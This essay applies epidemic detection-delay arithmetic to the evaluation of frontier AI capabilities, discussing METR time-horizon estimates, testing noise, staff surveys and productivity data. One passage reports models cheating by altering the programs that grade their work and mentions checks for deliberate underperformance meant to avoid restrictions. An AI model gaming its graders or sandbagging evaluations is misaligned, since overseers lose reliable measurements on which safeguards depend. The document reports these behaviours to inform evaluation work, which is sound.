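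The decision was easier to defend in April 2025, when the main evidence came from tests with the difficult parts removed. The criterion about remedy depends on how fast people can find and shut down copies, which tests of the model alone can't measure. OpenAI says it plans to make replication a tracked category as the research matures. Until it does, the safeguards on a model that can replicate will depend on whether the model has also crossed a threshold for another capability.

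## How much does late detection cost when something grows exponentially?

How far copies of a model could spread before anyone noticed them follows from a rule that applies to anything that grows exponentially, meaning anything that always takes the same time to double. If the delay is D and the doubling time is T, the number of doublings during the delay is D/T, and each one multiplies the total by 2:

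*growth during the delay = 2^(D/T)*

If a disease has 100 cases and the number doubles every 3 days, it will reach 800 after 9 days. The first 100 cases would have existed even with an immediate response, so a 9-day delay accounts for the other 700. The increase depends on how long the delay is relative to the doubling time. If the number of cases took a year to double, the same delay would add fewer than two cases.

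### When the test is less sensitive

A test can also detect a problem late because it isn't sensitive enough. Suppose one test detects an outbreak at 100 cases and another only at 1,000. However fast the outbreak grows, it will be ten times larger when the weaker test detects it. Growing tenfold takes about 3.3 doublings (2^3.3 is roughly 10), which is about 10 days if cases double every three days and more than 13 months if they double every four months.

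Making a test twice as sensitive helps as much as cutting the delay by one doubling time. A faster response can help as much as a far more sensitive test when something doubles every few days, but saving a few days helps very little when doubling takes months.

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitatively assessing early detection strategies for mitigating COVID-19 and future pandemics*, combine sensitivity and delay in one formula for the average number of people who have caught a disease by the time a monitoring system detects it:

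*cases at detection ≈ d × R₀^g / p*

- **d** is the number of cases the system must catch before it raises the alarm.
- **p** is the chance that it catches any one case.
- **R₀** is the number of people each patient infects, on average, at the start of an outbreak.
- **g** is the delay between infection and detection, counted in generations of infection.

R₀^g is the growth during the delay, measured in generations instead of doublings. Suppose a hospital system needs five hospital cases to raise the alarm, one infected person in 20 goes to hospital, each infected person infects 2.5 others, and the delay is three generations. The system would detect the outbreak at about 1,560 infections. If it needed half as many hospital cases, it would detect the outbreak at half that size. If the delay were instead cut to one generation, it would detect the outbreak at 250 infections.

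### Nine days in the COVID-19 epidemic

Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Challenges in control of COVID-19* that confirmed cases in European countries doubled about every 3 days (range 2.2 to 4.3) before governments restricted contact. The effect of a restriction typically took at least 9 days to appear in the data, long enough for cases to grow eightfold at that rate.

Much of that delay came from how countries found their cases. From 13 March 2020, the UK told people with symptoms to stay at home and tested them only if they later needed hospital care. Symptoms took about five days to appear after infection, and patients went to hospital about five days after that. Cases roughly tripled in each of those periods, so they grew about tenfold before anyone had a test result.

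A missed AI capability can go through similar stages.

| Stage | COVID-19 in the UK, March 2020 | A missed AI capability |
|---|---|---|
| Incubation | The virus multiplies before the patient has symptoms | The model has the ability, but nobody has found the instructions or tools that bring it out |
| Testing | The patient goes to hospital and waits for a result | Evaluators build, run and grade the tests |
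| Reporting | The result reaches the national figures | The finding reaches the people who decide on safeguards |
| Response | The government restricts contact and people comply | The company adds safeguards or halts development |

The formula depends only on the total delay, so saving a day at any stage has the same effect. A company that spends months improving its tests may gain less than one that starts testing earlier in training or gives its decision-makers the results sooner.

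The delay also makes it hard to judge whether a response is working. After the UK advised people to stay at home, confirmed cases kept growing at the old rate for about 9 days. Anyone checking after a week would have seen no effect, even if the measure was working. On 23 March, Pellis and colleagues told government advisers that waiting to see the effect of earlier closures would take too long, and the first national lockdown came into force the next day. They estimated that even doubling hospital capacity "only buys 3 days of reprieve".

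Until 20 March, the consensus among the government's scientific advisers was that cases were doubling every five to six days. At that rate, a 9-day delay would have allowed about threefold growth instead of eightfold. An organisation that knows how long it takes to respond can still badly underestimate how much growth a delay allows if it assumes too long a doubling time.

### Weeks of unnoticed spread

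The 9 days apply once officials are looking for an outbreak. *Cryptic transmission of SARS-CoV-2 in Washington state* (Bedford, Greninger and colleagues, 2020) describes a case in which officials focused their testing on the wrong people. Until 27 February 2020, US guidance prioritised testing people who had travelled to an affected area or met a known patient. On 28 February, a patient near Seattle who had not travelled tested positive.

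The virus gains about two mutations a month, so the differences between samples show roughly how long ago they had a common ancestor. Bedford and colleagues compared 455 viruses from Washington state and found that 84% belonged to one cluster. They estimated that the cluster had been spreading for three to six weeks before that positive test, doubling about every 3.4 days. At that rate it would have grown about 70-fold in three weeks, or more than 5,000-fold in six.

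The team also tested respiratory samples from a flu study. All 5,270 samples from 1 January to 20 February were negative. The virus had probably reached the area by early February, but it was still too rare to show up. Thousands of tests can therefore come back negative even when something is already growing fast.

### Acting one or two weeks earlier

Pei, Kandula and Shaman estimated how many COVID-19 cases and deaths the United States could have avoided by 3 May 2020 if control measures had started earlier. They fitted a computer model of the epidemic to data on cases, deaths and people's movements, then simulated the same measures starting before 15 March. Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's *COVID-19 Projections* gives the estimates.

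| Start of measures | Area | Confirmed cases avoided | Deaths avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week earlier | United States | 601,667 (53%) | 32,335 (49%) |
| One week earlier | New York area | 191,356 (73%) | 16,950 (78%) |
| Two weeks earlier | United States | 1,041,261 (91%) | 59,351 (91%) |
| Two weeks earlier | New York area | 254,087 (97%) | 21,175 (97%) |

With a doubling time of 3 days, the delay formula gives reductions of 80% for one week and 96% for two. The simulated results for New York are close to these, but the national reduction for one week is much smaller, which suggests that one doubling time shouldn't be applied to a whole country.

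These results come from a model whose assumptions the researchers call idealised. Officials acting on 1 March would have had less evidence, and the public might have been less willing to comply. But other simulations give similar results. The review *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic* reports that Dehning and colleagues found that starting social distancing in Germany five days earlier or later changed total cases by a factor of at least three. In a model by Yang and colleagues, acting five days early led to 40,991 cases and acting five days late led to 351,874. The ten-day difference multiplied cases by about 8.6, which corresponds to a doubling time of just over three days.

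Faster information can reduce both the harm and the severity of the response. *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* simulates a government that adjusts its restrictions as case numbers change. When the government saw case numbers 2 days late instead of 14, total cases were 80% lower and the average level of restrictions was 6.7% lower.

### How many people catch a virus before sewage reveals it?

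Instead of waiting for patients to reach hospital, laboratories can look for the virus in sewage. They can read the genetic material in sewage without deciding in advance which virus to look for, so in principle they can find one that nobody knows about. This is difficult because a new virus makes up a tiny share of that material.

Doctors in Wuhan discovered COVID-19 at about 3,413 cases. In Liu and colleagues' simulation of the outbreak, systematic hospital testing would have found it roughly three days sooner, at about 2,292 cases, while wastewater monitoring would have found it later, at about 4,575. Wastewater monitoring works better in small communities, where fewer people dilute the signal, and for diseases such as polio that send few patients to hospital. Hospital monitoring could have detected HIV, which can go unnoticed for years, 110 weeks earlier.

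In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues used three American wastewater studies to estimate how much genetic material a virus like the one that causes COVID-19 leaves in sewage. From this, they calculated that detecting a new virus like this by the time 1% of the local population had caught it would cost from $144,000 to $11.8 million a year at a single site. Detecting it by the time 0.01% had caught it would cost from $1.98 million to more than $1 billion a year.

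Lowering the detection threshold from 1% to 0.01% makes the system 100 times as sensitive, so it detects a virus about 6.6 doublings earlier, or 20 days if the virus doubles every 3 days. In the two cheaper studies, this added sensitivity raised the yearly cost by a factor of about 14 in one and 29 in the other.

The costs ranged widely because the studies differed so much. At the same infection rate, the virus's share of the genetic material was about 630 times as high in one study as in another. For a virus that doubles every 3 days, a difference that large would delay the alarm by four weeks. Grimm and colleagues suggest that differences in sewers and laboratory methods had a large effect. Enriching the samples for a list of known viruses made detection much cheaper, but could make an unexpected virus harder to find.

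Viruses that leave less material in sewage are even harder to detect. The Nucleic Acid Observatory (NAO) estimated that it would typically take three very large sequencing runs every week to catch a virus that sheds like influenza A before it had infected about 2% of people, or 20,000 in a city of a million.

Coverage is also limited. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of 27 sites in nine states, serving 13 million people. An outbreak elsewhere would have to spread to one of those sites before the network could detect it. The network has found a single measles case among more than a million people, but SecureBio (2026), which now runs the NAO's work, cautions that nobody knows how many cases it missed.

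As of March 2026, the network's fastest time from collecting a sample to notifying health officials was 7 days. SecureBio has since received $17.2 million from the OpenAI Foundation, partly to cut its usual time from 14 days to 3. If infections double every 3 days, raising the alarm 11 days earlier would mean about a thirteenth as many infections at that point. A test 13 times as sensitive would have the same effect.

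### A capability recognised three months late

AI capabilities grow much more slowly than COVID-19 did. Suppose the time horizon of a company's best model doubles every four months, which is close to recent estimates, and the company recognises a dangerous ability three months late. During the delay, the time horizon grows by a factor of 2^(3/4), or about 1.7. If the ability appeared when the best model could complete ten-hour tasks, the best model could complete 17-hour tasks by the time the company recognised it. If safeguards took another three months to put in place, the time horizon would reach 28 hours.

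A factor of 1.7 is much smaller than the eightfold growth in the epidemic, and over a three-month delay it hardly matters that the growth is exponential. If the time horizon had kept rising at its initial rate in hours per month, it would have gained about five hours in that time instead of seven. Over a year, it would have gained only 21 hours instead of 70. The case for treating a miss as exceptionally serious is therefore much stronger if the miss lasts for several doublings.

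An insensitive test could cause a miss that long, and at this pace of growth it is a greater risk to a company than slow meetings. If the test registered the ability only when the model's time horizon was ten times as long as when the ability first appeared, the company would learn of it 13 months late, even if it ran the test every day and reported the results at once.

### Where the comparison with epidemics fails

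Harm is harder to predict from a model's capability than from the size of an epidemic. Twice as many infections cause roughly twice as many deaths, at least until hospitals fill up. A model with twice the time horizon of its predecessor might do no more harm, or it might complete an attack that the earlier model always failed to finish. If harm rose with the square of the time horizon, the three-month delay would multiply it by 2.8, compared with 1.7 if harm rose in proportion to the time horizon.

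Epidemics also run out of people to infect. If 10% of a city has had a virus, the total can't double four more times, so the delay formula eventually overstates the harm from a delay. A shortage of chips could limit AI progress in a similar way, but nobody knows how far away that limit is.

Governments can also reverse an epidemic's spread, although they cannot undo the deaths that occurred during the delay. Scientific American's *Counterfactual Experiments Are Crucial but Easy to Misunderstand* describes an estimate by Flaxman and colleagues that interventions in 11 European countries prevented about 3.1 million deaths by the end of April 2020. Early outbreaks in Germany and on the American west coast died out after vigorous public health work, according to a summary published with Bedford and colleagues' study.

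Halting AI development doesn't undo the progress already made. The company can delete a model, but its researchers still know which training methods worked, and so does anyone who has copied them. If the company responds three months late, the knowledge gained in those months remains. Delay therefore matters more than in an epidemic that officials can still suppress. But knowledge does no harm until someone uses it, and a company can restrict access to a model far more easily than a government can isolate a virus. Competitors might also have found the same methods a few months later.

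If growth accelerates, the same delay becomes more costly each time.

| Doubling time | Growth during a three-month delay |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.7× |
| 3 months | 2× |
| 2 months | 2.8× |
| 1 month | 8× |

A company that estimated its doubling time from past progress would then repeat the mistake of the British advisers, and its procedures could become too slow even if nobody changed them. Late detection might also contribute to the acceleration. *Long Diagnostic Delay with Unknown Transmission Route* found that in Japanese prefectures in early 2020, cases later doubled faster where more patients with an unknown source of infection had waited at least six days for a diagnosis. This is only a correlation, but it makes sense that patients who don't know they are infected pass the virus to more people. A company that let an underestimated model speed up its research could create a similar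 effect.

The argument for urgency is much weaker if growth is linear. If a capability gains ten points a month on some scale, a three-month delay in detection always adds 30 points, which is a 30% increase from a score of 100 but less than 8% from a score of 400. Thirty points could still be enough to cause a disaster, but a developer that was unsure about a test result could wait for better evidence, knowing that each extra month would add no more than the last.

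## How noisy are the measurements near a threshold?

Waiting for better evidence helps a developer only if more testing would make the answer clearer. METR's time horizon estimates show how hard it can be to get a clearer answer near the limit of what a test can measure. In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. If time horizons double every four months, that range covers more than 14 months of progress.

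Some of this uncertainty is random noise, which pushes results up or down by chance and tends to average out as testers collect more data. Systematic error pushes every result in the same direction, so more data doesn't reduce it and makes people more confident in a wrong answer.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR first times people on its tasks, most of which are problems in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people are skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average. METR takes the geometric mean of the times for their successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the result is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses estimates.

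The model then attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task. In a March 2026 analysis, METR (2026) sets out the formula, which simplifies to:

*p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)*

- **p** is the chance that the model succeeds.
- **t** is how long the task takes a person.
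- **h** is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives 1/(1 + 1), or 50%.
- **β** is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

METR's figures for Opus 4.6 imply a β of about 0.6, which gives these chances of success:

| Time the task takes a person | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour | 82% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |
| 48 hours | 30% |

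Because the curve falls so gently, a small error in the success rate causes a large error in the time horizon. If luck had raised Opus 4.6's success rate on the 12-hour tasks from 50% to 60%, a curve with the same slope would have put its time horizon at nearly 24 hours, which would have looked like four months of progress.

The results for easy tasks also affect the estimate. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its performance had improved. The model's occasional failures on trivial tasks had flattened the curve, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. METR tried several other reasonable curves, and some reduced the time horizons of recent models by as much as 35%. In early 2026, it also found an error in its calculations, and correcting it lowered recent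 estimates by up to 20%.

### The latest estimates

The time horizon of the best models has recently doubled about every four months, compared with about seven months in METR's first study, which covered 2019 to 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks of about five hours, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours two and a half months later. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

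The intervals for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview overlap so much that we can't tell from these figures alone which model was better. Both intervals also extend further above the estimate than below it. For Opus 4.6, the upper end is five and a half times the 12-hour estimate, or nearly ten months of progress at the recent pace, while the lower end is less than five months below it. A developer that treated 12 hours as the model's true ability therefore risked a larger underestimate than overestimate.

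To calculate an interval, METR repeatedly draws a random set from its tasks. Some tasks appear twice in a draw and others not at all. METR fits a new curve to each draw and sees how much the time horizon changes. If a model's time horizon is one hour, there are plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that, so leaving out a few makes little difference.

Opus 4.6 was near the end of the range that METR's tasks could measure. METR had about 230 tasks, and none took a person more than 30 hours. Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks with an estimated length of over eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and always failed the other five. If a draw omits most of those five, the curve has little reason to fall at the long end, and it may not drop to 50% until well past the longest task. The upper limit of 66 hours is more than twice the length of any task METR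 had.

METR (2026) narrowed the confidence intervals in January 2026 by adding more long tasks, but it had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours. Timing people on a two-week task means paying several professionals for two weeks each, and some of them will fail. Cotra, who works at METR, suspected in March that METR might struggle to create software tasks hard enough to measure models through the end of the year.

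In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The update includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

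### More attempts or more tasks?

A model's test score varies partly because the model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The score also depends on which tasks were chosen, since the model might do better or worse on other tasks that take people just as long. Repeating the attempts reduces only the variation between attempts.

GPT-5's success rate varied widely between tasks, even among those close to its time horizon, which take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It passed about a third of these tasks on every attempt, failed about a third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeat attempts therefore gave METR no new information on about two-thirds of the tasks.

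If testers use n tasks and make k attempts at each, the random error in the overall pass rate is:

*error = √(T/n + R/(n × k))*

T measures how much the true pass rates differ between tasks, and R measures how much a single attempt at the same task varies. Extra attempts reduce only the R term. For a pattern like GPT-5's, with a 50% chance of success on each mixed task, T is 1/6 and R is 1/12.

| Tasks | Attempts at each | Total attempts | Typical error in the pass rate |
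|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 15.8 points |
| 10 | 6 | 60 | 13.4 points |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 12.9 points |
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 7.9 points |
| 60 | 1 | 60 | 6.5 points |

A thousand attempts at ten tasks leave a larger error than one attempt at each of 40 tasks. With those ten tasks, more attempts could never bring the error below 12.9 points. On the curve for Opus 4.6, an error of that size changes the time horizon by more than a factor of two in either direction.

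Similar tasks also add less information than the same number of unrelated tasks. METR's roughly 230 tasks belong to about 80 families of one to 20 tasks each. A model that can solve one task in a family can often solve the others, so METR gives each task less weight the larger its family is. A family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

A few tasks can change a result substantially, as they did for Opus 4.6. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and when METR left those out, the model's estimated time horizon fell from just under 12 hours to seven hours and 11 minutes. Four machine learning problems accounted for almost all of the difference between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 on the public tasks. Opus 4.5 had solved each of them at most half the time, while Opus 4.6 solved three on every attempt and the fourth on 86% of attempts.

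Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on any of the public tasks, and the high scores seem legitimate. The model may simply be very good at the kind of optimisation those four problems require. Still, it would have been reasonable to exclude the public tasks, and doing so would have made the model look about three months less advanced.

METR considers the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty, often large enough to double or halve a time horizon. Most of the other reasonable choices it tried gave results within the existing confidence intervals.

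### A dangerous model that fails the test

Developers eventually have to turn a score into a decision. A company might, for example, flag a model as dangerous if it passes at least five of ten independent tasks drawn from a large pool of similar ones. A model that would pass 60% of the whole pool passes six of the ten on average, so the company seems likely to flag it correctly.

But the model has an 11.1% chance of passing exactly four tasks, 4.2% of passing three, 1.1% of passing two, and 0.2% of passing one or none. These add up to about a 17% chance that the company misses the capability. With 40 tasks and the same 50% bar, the chance falls to about 7%.

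| Share of the whole pool the model can pass | Type of error | Chance with 10 tasks | Chance with 40 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | False alarm | 37% | 13% |
| 50% | Miss | 38% | 44% |
| 60% | Miss | 17% | 7% |
| 80% | Miss | 0.6% | under 0.001% |

A longer test is much better at classifying models that are clearly above or below the threshold, but a model exactly at the threshold is nearly as likely to fail as to pass however many tasks there are. The miss rate at the threshold is slightly lower with ten tasks than with 40 only because passing exactly half the tasks counts as crossing it, and exactly five passes out of ten is more likely than exactly 20 out of 40.

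Repeating the ten tasks might not help. If the model always passes 60% of the tasks in the pool and always fails the other 40%, a company that happened to draw six tasks the model fails will see the same six failures on every repetition. The chance of a miss is still 17% after 100 attempts per task, though the company might feel more confident because 1,000 attempts look like a lot of evidence.

A new set of tasks gives the company a better second chance to detect the capability, especially if its models keep improving. On a curve as steep as the one for Opus 4.6, a model with twice the time horizon would pass about 69% of the pool instead of 60%. If the company tested that model on ten new tasks four months after the first test, it would have about a 5% chance of missing the capability again. The chance of missing it both times would be less than 1%. A miss caused purely by bad luck is therefore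 likely to last one round of testing, and its consequences depend mainly on what happens in those four months.

### Errors that don't cancel out

Now suppose the same company gives its model poor tools, so the model passes only 45% of the tasks when it could pass 60% with better tools. With ten tasks, the company has about a 50% chance of missing the capability. With 40 tasks, the chance rises to more than two-thirds, and with 1,000 the company will almost certainly miss it. A larger test measures the model's performance with poor tools more precisely, which makes the company more likely to reach the wrong conclusion about what the model can do. The company would repeat the mistake if it tested its next model with the same tools.

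METR tries to avoid this by first testing each new model on a small separate set of tasks. Its staff choose the agent program that best suits the model, fix failures unrelated to the model's ability, and later check whether its budget was large enough to finish the work. An evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, but a developer's customers may have months to find better instructions and tools, which could bring out abilities that METR did not see.

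Refusals can cause an even larger error. In OpenAI's practical biology test, GPT-6 Astra's score changed by 27 points depending on how refusals were handled. Chance alone would typically move the score by about six points.

A model might also deliberately perform badly if it could tell that a high score would lead to restrictions. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes checking GPT-5 for this. An AI system reviewed the model's written reasoning, which helped METR determine that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist on whether the results could be misleading. However, a model may not write down everything that affects its behaviour, and METR had to rely on OpenAI's answers.

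The same review found many cases in which GPT-5 had cheated. Cheating usually raises scores, for instance when a model finds the program that grades its work and changes the result instead of solving the problem. METR now uses language models and keyword searches to find attempts that may involve cheating, and several people review these before correcting the scores. Changing a pass to a fail removes the inflation, but it can understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved the problem honestly if it had tried.

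The human times also contain errors. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of its researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. A task that looks exceptionally long is often one whose length someone has overestimated, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than METR's figures suggest. Correcting for this might lower the time horizons of the best models by around 30%, though METR thinks any reduction from zero to 60% is possible.

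METR also leaves out people who tried a task and failed, which has the opposite effect. If three people finish in four hours and three others give up after ten, averaging only the successful times makes the task look easier than it is. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises the models' time horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people could change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is nearly five months of progress at the recent pace.

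Most of these errors have much less effect on the doubling time. If METR overestimated every task's length by half, a model with a true time horizon of four hours would appear to have one of six, and its successor's eight hours would appear to be 12, which is still twice as long. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. The analysis couldn't rule out that METR had given the hardest tasks to its most skilled people, which would create a bias that might matter more.

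A company may know quite accurately how fast its models are approaching a threshold without knowing how close they are. Even the speed is hard to interpret, because equal proportional increases in task length are not equally difficult for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

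### From tasks to research

None of the developers defines its threshold for AI research in hours, so a company that uses a time horizon as evidence has to judge how long a task a model must complete before it could replace a research team. The tasks METR can score automatically are easier than most research in several ways. They come with clear instructions and a clear standard of success, and they need no knowledge of earlier decisions or discussions with colleagues. METR compares the people it times to new hires or freelancers. An employee who already knew the project might finish the same work much faster, so a model with an eight-hour time horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced researcher does in a day.

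METR found that models do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on real tasks assigned by employees than on the easier ones in METR's original set. These differences make a false alarm more likely if the company takes the number of hours literally.

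Cotra gives a reason why measurements could instead understate what AI agents can do. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide, but a project that takes several months usually consists of smaller pieces. If AI agents could reliably complete 80-hour tasks, some could plan a large project while others did the parts, and the team might finish work far beyond the time horizon of any one agent. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project precisely enough could itself be a two-month task. But a company that tests one agent at a time would not learn how much a team can do.

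### When the tasks run out

A test can show that a model lacks an ability only if the model fails. In June 2026, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 a quick test with 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to set an upper limit on what the model could do. Mythos 5 did too well for METR to set one, and it solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests.

METR still concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to "fully and reliably automate" leading research projects lasting several weeks. It had seen the model occasionally misread subtle instructions and, on a separate, more open-ended research task, choose poorly which metrics to focus on and which information to prioritise. The results were consistent with the model being about as capable as past trends predicted, and a small amount of information from Anthropic supported this. METR wrote that a more confident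 assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

Relying on the trend is risky when the capability in question could change the trend. If a model had a time horizon of 16 hours in March 2026 and the best models kept doubling theirs every four months, the best would reach 64 hours by November. If AI research automation had cut the doubling time to two months, the best would reach 256 hours. A company could not distinguish these cases using only tasks of 30 hours or less, so it could miss the acceleration by assuming that its new model was on trend.

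METR (2026) examined Claude Mythos 5.2 in September, relying mainly on one task without a fixed maximum score, a questionnaire that Anthropic filled in, and an interview with a researcher. The task was a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a challenge to train a small language model as quickly as possible. A more capable AI can always reduce the training time further, so the test takes much longer to saturate than one made up of pass-or-fail items.

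METR concluded that Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results are easy to check, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Repeating one task many times doesn't measure how much the result would change with a different task. The questionnaire and the interview are broader, but they depend on what Anthropic's staff know and choose to share, and Anthropic could also edit METR's summary before publication.

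The November update adds tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the results useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America reports that METR now rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on test design, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

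Such tasks are closer to a research scientist's daily work, but scores like these are hard to turn into a trend. A grade of "borderline" depends on the grader, and nobody can say how many months separate "clearly below" from "borderline above". METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish.

METR has also begun to measure how much a model helps people. In its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Fable 5 worked about 1.8 times as fast as those using Opus 4.6, though again on only one task. METR's November assessment of acceleration at Anthropic drew on a broader capability index and much more internal information, but METR still found that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted "had multiple plausible interpretations".

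### The survey of 16 staff

A company can also ask the people who use a model every day. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded, mainly from a survey of 16 staff, that Claude Opus 4.6 was far from being able to automate research. Anthropic acknowledged in its risk report that existing methods were becoming saturated, and hoped to develop new ones.

In its review of the report, METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the small sample, Anthropic's framing of the survey, and answer options that were not detailed enough. METR's own earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to questions like these. Anthropic had also counted one person's missing answer as a "no".

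The miscount has the least effect on the statistics. If all 16 people in a random sample of staff say that a model can't do something, up to about 17% of all staff could still believe that it can, at the 95% confidence level. With 15 people, the limit would be 18%.

A larger survey would measure opinion more precisely and so narrow that range, but the opinion would not necessarily be more accurate. Colleagues use the same tools, see the same demonstrations and talk to one another, so 160 of them could share a mistake that 16 had made. As with a family of similar tasks, each extra answer adds less information than the one before.

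Detailed answer options address a different weakness, which is that a yes-or-no question can't show partial progress. Someone asked only whether a model could replace a researcher would say "no" whether it could do a tenth of the job or nine-tenths. METR made a related criticism of Anthropic's whole argument, that it overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research, and so contribute to the danger, well before it could fully automate that research.

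METR recommended that Anthropic survey more people, change the framing, offer more detailed answers and report other evidence that might give earlier warning. Later evidence led METR to accept Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, but without that evidence METR would probably have disagreed.

Anthropic planned to revise the report in response, so METR wrote two reviews, one of the version it first received and one that accounted for the expected changes. It recommended that readers use the first. Anthropic could correct the miscount and describe the survey more carefully, but revising the report couldn't make the 16 answers a better measurement of what Opus 4.6 could do in February.

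## Can a developer's productivity data reveal the capability in time?

A company can measure how much more its staff get done with a model's help, instead of asking them whether the model could replace them. It can count the code they write, ask how fast they work, estimate how much of its research AI leads, or track how quickly its finished models improve. These data come from real research rather than test tasks, but the company can collect them only once staff are using the model.

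### Why the effect appears late

Suppose a company finishes a model that can do much of its researchers' work. Most staff get access a month later and spend another two months learning which jobs to give it. Their experiments feed into a new model, which finishes training in month six. The company's models don't begin to improve faster until then, and it takes even longer to be sure that they have.

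How much longer depends on the noise in the scores. Suppose scores on some index normally rise by *g* points a month, and any one score can be off by *e* points. If progress becomes *s* times as fast, the models pull ahead of the old trend by (s − 1) × g points a month. A company that waits until the gap is twice the possible error will wait:

*months to notice = 2e / ((s − 1) × g)*

If g is one point and e is two, the company needs four months to notice that its pace has doubled, eight to notice that it is 1.5 times as fast, and 16 to notice that it is 1.25 times as fast. In the example, it would recognise a doubled pace in month ten. Even if time horizons kept doubling only every four months, they would grow more than fivefold over those ten months.

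The company then has to work out how much of the change AI caused. Suppose research output quadruples in a year when staff doubles. If twice as many people would have done twice the work without AI, AI accounts for the other doubling. If newcomers duplicate some of their colleagues' work, so that the larger staff would have produced only 1.4 times as much, AI accounts for a factor of nearly 2.9. New chips complicate the calculation further because they would have raised output even without AI.

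Anthropic's own staff disagree about what accelerated the company's work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one researcher told METR hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they tried far more with AI. METR judged that AI caused most of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. A company that examined the causes only in late 2025 could have credited hiring and continued to do so after AI became the main cause.

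### Code written

The amount of code is easy to count, but it is a very indirect measure of progress in AI. Before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's code. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%. Anthropic counts only lines that staff have merged into its production code and that its records attribute to Claude. The true share may be higher, because those records have gaps and other software generates some of the remaining lines.

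Redwood Research guessed in October 2025 that when AI writes 90% of a company's code, engineers would get less than twice as much done, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of code with very little value. The 90% share alone might suggest a tenfold gain.

The amount of code per engineer is a little more informative. At Anthropic it stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It reached 2.5 times that level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Anthropic says the last figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain.

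Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so Kwa estimated the true gain with a Cobb-Douglas function that puts half the weight on code and half on all other work. If AI helps only with coding, eight times as much code gives a labour uplift of √8, or about 2.8. The estimate falls if the new code is less useful than the old.

| Assumption about the new code | Labour uplift |
|---|---|
| Each line is worth as much as before | 2.8× |
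| AI speeds up low-stakes code much more than important code | 2.3–2.7× |
| The same, and AI uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same job | 1.8–2.1× |

The figure of 1.83 comes from only ten developers, who used AI tools from early 2025. Kwa doubts that wordier code could explain more than about a factor of two. By late 2025 AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code, but output per person still more than tripled over the next two quarters. Kwa's central estimate for the uplift from coding agents is about 2.5, though others at METR disagree.

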